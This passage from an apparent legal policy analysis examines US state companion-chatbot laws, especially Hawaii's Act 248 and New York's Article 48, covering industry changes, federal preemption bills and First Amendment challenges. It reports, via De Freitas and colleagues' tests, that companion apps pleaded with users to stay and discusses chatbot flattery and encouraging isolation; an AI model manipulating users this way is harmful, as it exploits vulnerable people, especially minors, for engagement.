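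Large companies may prefer common rules even when those rules restrict them. Parsons (2026) explained in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* that a company that pays for safeguards doesn't want to compete with one that doesn't. This is the informed opinion of a lawyer in private practice, not a survey of companies. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with it. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure with a full set of chatbot rules, then paused it while legislators worked on the bills that led to Adam's Law. A less generous explanation is that OpenAI wanted to write the rules itself. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes".

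Small companies probably spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance, although no published figures show how much larger. That justifies simpler paperwork for them, but not weaker limits on what their products do to children. In De Freitas and colleagues' tests, most of the apps that pleaded with users to stay were dedicated companions, the kind of product a start-up is likely to sell.

### What companies have changed so far

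Two large companies changed their products for teenagers before most of these laws existed. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Under-18s could still use other features, such as making stories with characters. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about the effects of open-ended chats on teenagers, and didn't name a state law as a reason.

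OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it. It said it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, among others. In January 2026 it began to roll out age prediction, which estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day the person is active. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers, and an adult can correct the mistake by proving their age. OpenAI presented both changes as safety measures, not as compliance with a companion chatbot law.

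The dates make it hard to credit the statutes for these changes. Newsom signed SB 243 about two weeks after OpenAI released its controls and about two weeks before Character.AI's announcement, and SB 243 doesn't require a company to exclude minors or predict anyone's age. Both companies did more than the law then required, while families were suing them and regulators were asking questions. Lawsuits and publicity therefore probably mattered more than any single statute, though both companies could also see stricter bills coming. Article 48 will be a clearer test because no earlier state law banned a chatbot from giving a teenager its opinion. If chatbots stop doing that in New York in January 2027 but continue elsewhere, the law will be the most likely reason.

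## Federal preemption and constitutional challenges

Congress could displace all seven statutes with a single act but has not done so. Courts are more likely to strike down individual provisions, mostly on free-speech grounds. Most of Act 248 should survive such a challenge, though its ban on discouraging minors from leaving a chat is vulnerable. New York's bans on opinions and flattery are more vulnerable than any provision of Hawaii's law.

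### The executive order against state AI laws

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of differing state laws. The order does not displace Act 248 or any other state statute, because an executive order only instructs federal officials. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes an act or when an agency makes a rule under powers Congress has given it.

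Those instructions can still put pressure on a state:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny some broadband money to the states that passed them.
- Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws while they receive the money.
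- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

The order's only exception for child safety laws applies to a bill that Trump told his advisers to draft. The bill would preempt state AI laws but leave "otherwise lawful" child safety protections alone. The exception doesn't stop the task force from suing over a state's rules for minors, and it may not cover all of Act 248, because the crisis protocol and the AI notice also protect adults.

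The task force would need a legal basis other than the order itself. One argument the order suggests is that a state has unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce. Act 248 is open to this argument because it has no express territorial limit, though a court would probably read one in. Differing state rules burden companies, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sales even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The deception theory is weaker because requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is software hardly alters a truthful output.

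The grant conditions may be a more practical threat. If Hawaii agreed not to enforce Act 248 in return for a grant, nobody else could enforce it, because the act bars private suits. In California and Washington, individuals could still sue.

Operators might also invoke Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence is weak because a companion chatbot generates its own replies.

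### Bills in Congress

The table shows how four federal proposals would affect state chatbot laws.

| Proposal | Progress | Effect on state chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | The House passed it on 29 June 2026 | Overrides only conflicting laws and keeps stronger protections for minors |
| GUARD Act | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it | Keeps laws that protect chatbot users at least as well |
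| House draft on AI models | Two members released it in June 2026 | Bars state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
| Senate draft on AI companies | Reuters reported it in September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws |

The KIDS Act has advanced furthest in Congress. The House passed it 267 to 117, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, and it includes a set of chatbot rules called the SAFE BOTS Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes it as a floor that states can build on. A state law would conflict with it only if a company couldn't obey both laws or if the state law obstructed Congress's aims.

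None of the seven statutes obviously fails that test. The federal chatbot rules would apply when an operator "should have known" that a user was a minor, as most of Georgia's do. Hawaii's standard of reasonable certainty is less strict, but an operator could meet the federal standard without breaking Act 248.

Members of Congress disagree about the preemption clause. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) quotes Senator Maria Cantwell as saying the clause would have prevented landmark social media cases in California. Representative Frank Pallone answered that the clause was meant to let states pass stronger laws. The Congressional Research Service's reading supports Pallone, because the bill expressly preserves state product liability law and stronger protections for minors.

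The GUARD Act could be less favorable to Hawaii. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that states could apply their own laws if they were "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal one. Act 248 lets a chatbot act as a child's boyfriend and requires no age check, so it would be less likely to meet a strict federal standard than California's law or New York's second law.

The Senate Commerce Committee advanced two more chatbot bills in August, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act (*Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative chatbot design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots. Senators removed its private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill's design limits would overlap with Hawaii's rules on rewards and on discouraging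 users from leaving, so a preemption clause in the final version could override those rules.

General AI bills threaten these state laws more than child-safety bills do. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* notes that the KIDS Act leaves out preemption of state AI laws, a Silicon Valley priority that Senate Republicans were expected to take up. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September Senate draft would preempt state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Unless the draft exempted chatbot or child-safety laws, it could displace all seven statutes.

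The House draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* is narrower. Its ban on state laws about model development probably wouldn't affect Act 248, which regulates finished companions rather than the training of models. By December the risk of preemption had fallen somewhat. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three major proposals on advanced AI would override stronger state laws.

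Congress could still add a preemption clause to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that senators hoped to use that bill to pass child safety measures. The Senate's version already has a measure that would help victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms, which is a different subject from chatbot rules. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again in the next Congress.

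### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The First Amendment limits these statutes only where they restrict or compel speech. The best-known ruling on whether a companion chatbot's replies are speech came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss claims including product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

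Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. Law professor Eric Goldman suspected that the words "at this stage" would encourage the defence lawyers to raise the argument again later (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The case settled in January 2026 before they could.

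No appeals court ruled on the question either. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Conway's order is therefore one trial judge's provisional view and doesn't bind other courts.

The boldest argument available to the states is that a language model's output isn't speech, because the model has no human intent or expressive purpose and generates text by statistical methods. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made this argument in a brief in Garcia's case. FIRE, a free-speech group, replied that courts have long applied the First Amendment to new technologies as fully as to the printing press.

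The states shouldn't rely on the clinic's argument, because people write the instructions that give a companion its character, and an adult who wants to read its replies has her own rights whether or not the machine intends anything. A court will probably treat at least some of these rules as limits on speech, so the outcome will depend on which legal test it applies.

### Notices, limits on replies and age checks

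The Congressional Research Service's analysis of the KIDS Act sets out the constitutional tests, of which strict scrutiny is the hardest for a state to pass. The table applies these tests to the kinds of rules in the chatbot statutes.

| Kind of rule | Likely test | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an uncontroversial fact about the company's own product | Lenient disclosure test | A reasonable link to a sufficient interest, without undue burden |
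| Other compelled messages | Strict scrutiny, or intermediate if the speech is commercial | As below for each test |
| Limits that depend on what a reply communicates | Strict scrutiny, or intermediate if the speech is commercial | For strict scrutiny, a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Age check before material that is obscene for minors | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
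| Age check before other material | Unsettled, with some courts using strict scrutiny | As above for each test |
| Limits on design that don't depend on content | Intermediate scrutiny, or rational basis if they don't restrict speech | For rational basis, a conceivable reason for the law |

Act 248's notice that a companion is AI should get the lenient test because it states a plain fact about the operator's product and the operator chooses the words.

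The industry is challenging a different kind of notice in court, the mental health warnings that some states require on social media. In November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over warnings that companies must show in the state's own words, according to *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). A month earlier, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reported a challenge to California's social media warnings. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. If these suits succeed, California's warning that companions may not suit some minors will be the notice in the chatbot laws most vulnerable to challenge, because it expresses a judgement about risk.

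Limits on what a chatbot may say are harder to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down, finding the evidence of harm too weak. The evidence that chatbots harm children by pleading with them to stay has a similar weakness, since De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults and mostly found short delays in leaving.

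The states would answer that they are regulating how a product works, not the ideas it expresses. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have found that some limits on platforms' design features don't restrict speech. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii, California and Washington, largely refused to block California's limits on addictive feeds for minors. It blocked a rule that hid the number of "likes" from minors by default, because that rule depended on content. Hawaii's ban on unpredictable rewards resembles the feed limits, but its ban on discouraging users from disengaging is about the content of replies.

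The leading case on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring adult websites to verify users' ages. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law covered material that is obscene for minors. Georgia similarly requires an age check before users can access sexually explicit features, so that requirement has a good chance of surviving. *Paxton* gives less support to New York's requirement, which applies even to non-obscene material, such as a chatbot's memory that a user is getting divorced.

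NetChoice has also sued to block New York's law on addictive feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The suit matters for chatbots because Article 48 takes its permitted age checks from the rules under that law. If a court blocked those rules, operators might still be able to use Article 48's interim test of a reasonable method. Act 248 requires no age check, so the dispute does not affect it.

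### The ruling on Hawaii's election deepfake law

On 30 January 2026, Shanlyn Park, a federal judge in Honolulu, struck down another of Hawaii's AI laws and permanently barred the state from enforcing it (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). The law, Act 191 of 2024, restricted realistic but false digital media about candidates in election years unless it carried a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Green had challenged it.

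The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains several points that a chatbot company could use against Act 248:

- Park accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but the law still failed strict scrutiny. A worthy aim such as protecting children may not save Act 248 either.
- She noted that the record didn't show whether legislators had considered actual examples of deepfakes affecting elections. The findings in Act 248 are open to the same criticism.
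- She treated exemptions for broadcasters and some other companies as discrimination between speakers. Act 248 exempts app stores, search engines and some model developers, though Hawaii has a better reason for this because they don't control a companion's replies.
- The plaintiffs didn't have to wait until the state prosecuted them. It was enough that they were censoring themselves and that officials hadn't promised not to enforce the law.

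Park also found the law unconstitutionally vague, according to Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog.

Unlike Act 248, Act 191 restricted political speech, which gets the strongest constitutional protection, and made violations a crime. It also required disclaimers on satire, which can spoil the joke, while labeling a homework answer "AI" doesn't make it less useful. The ruling on Act 191 doesn't bind other judges, but it suggests that courts may not defer to Hawaii's legislature when it regulates AI speech.

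### Which parts of Act 248 are most exposed

The table ranks the act's main provisions from most to least exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

| Rank | Provision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban on discouraging minors from leaving | Depends on what a reply communicates, is vague and has no defence of reasonable measures |
| 2 | Ban on claims to provide professional mental health care | Covers true claims as well as false ones |
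| 3 | Measures against encouraging serious violence | Limits replies to adults too, but is close to speech that states may punish |
| 4 | Limits on sexual content for minors | States may restrict such material, but Hawaii didn't use the legal test for obscenity |
| 5 | Crisis referrals and annual reports | Compel speech, but mostly facts |
| 6 | AI notice | States a plain fact about the operator's own product |
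| 7 | Ban on unpredictable rewards, and screen-time tools | Regulate design more than speech |

Hawaii's best defence of the first provision is that it restricts a sales technique. The ban covers pleas to stay in a conversation, whatever its topic, and the operator may profit when a plea works. A judge could make the ban easier to defend by reading it to cover only replies that the operator designed to keep minors online. But Park refused to narrow the deepfake law because she thought its wording was clear, and another judge might do the same here. The legislature could solve most of the problem by adding the words "reasonable measures".

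The second provision is vulnerable in fewer cases. States may ban misleading commercial claims, so Hawaii can stop a romance app from calling itself a therapist. A licensed clinic that truthfully describes its own companion would have a strong argument for an exception.

The crisis referral requirement is more open to a First Amendment challenge than the AI notice because it makes operators direct users to someone else's service. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test for required disclosures to notices that clinics had to give about services they didn't provide. A court would still probably uphold Hawaii's rule because it requires only reasonable efforts, doesn't prescribe wording, and serves one of the strongest government interests, preventing suicide.

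The annual report requirement has a similar problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which Park cited, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. Hawaii requires less controversial information, namely a count of referrals and a description of safety procedures.

If a court struck down one of these provisions, the others would probably survive, because Hawaii's code generally lets the rest of a law stand.

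### Why Article 48 is easier to attack

New York's bans on chatbot opinions and flattery are more exposed to constitutional challenge than Hawaii's ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay. Suppose a 17-year-old who will vote next year asks a chatbot whether it finds a candidate's tax plan convincing. An answer framed as the chatbot's own opinion would violate Article 48, even though she asked for it and the subject is politics. Act 248 does not restrict such an answer.

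The bans also affect adults who won't take an age check. A 60-year-old who uses a chatbot only to discuss novels would lose access to its opinions. Because Article 48 covers almost any chatbot, New York would struggle to argue that the law is narrowly tailored to the danger of simulated friendship. Challengers could also cite the vagueness of "flattery."

New York has a reasonable defence of the ban on opinions. Software arguably has no opinions, so a reply framed as one misleads a child about what she is talking to. The chatbot can also still give the same advice in neutral words. The state could cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court made it harder to strike down a whole law without weighing its valid uses against its invalid ones. Article 48's bans on promoting suicide and encouraging isolation would help the state in that weighing.

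New York's ban on flattery is harder to defend because California's Adam's Law shows that a state can achieve the same purpose with a less restrictive rule. Under strict scrutiny, New York would have to explain why such a rule wouldn't be enough.
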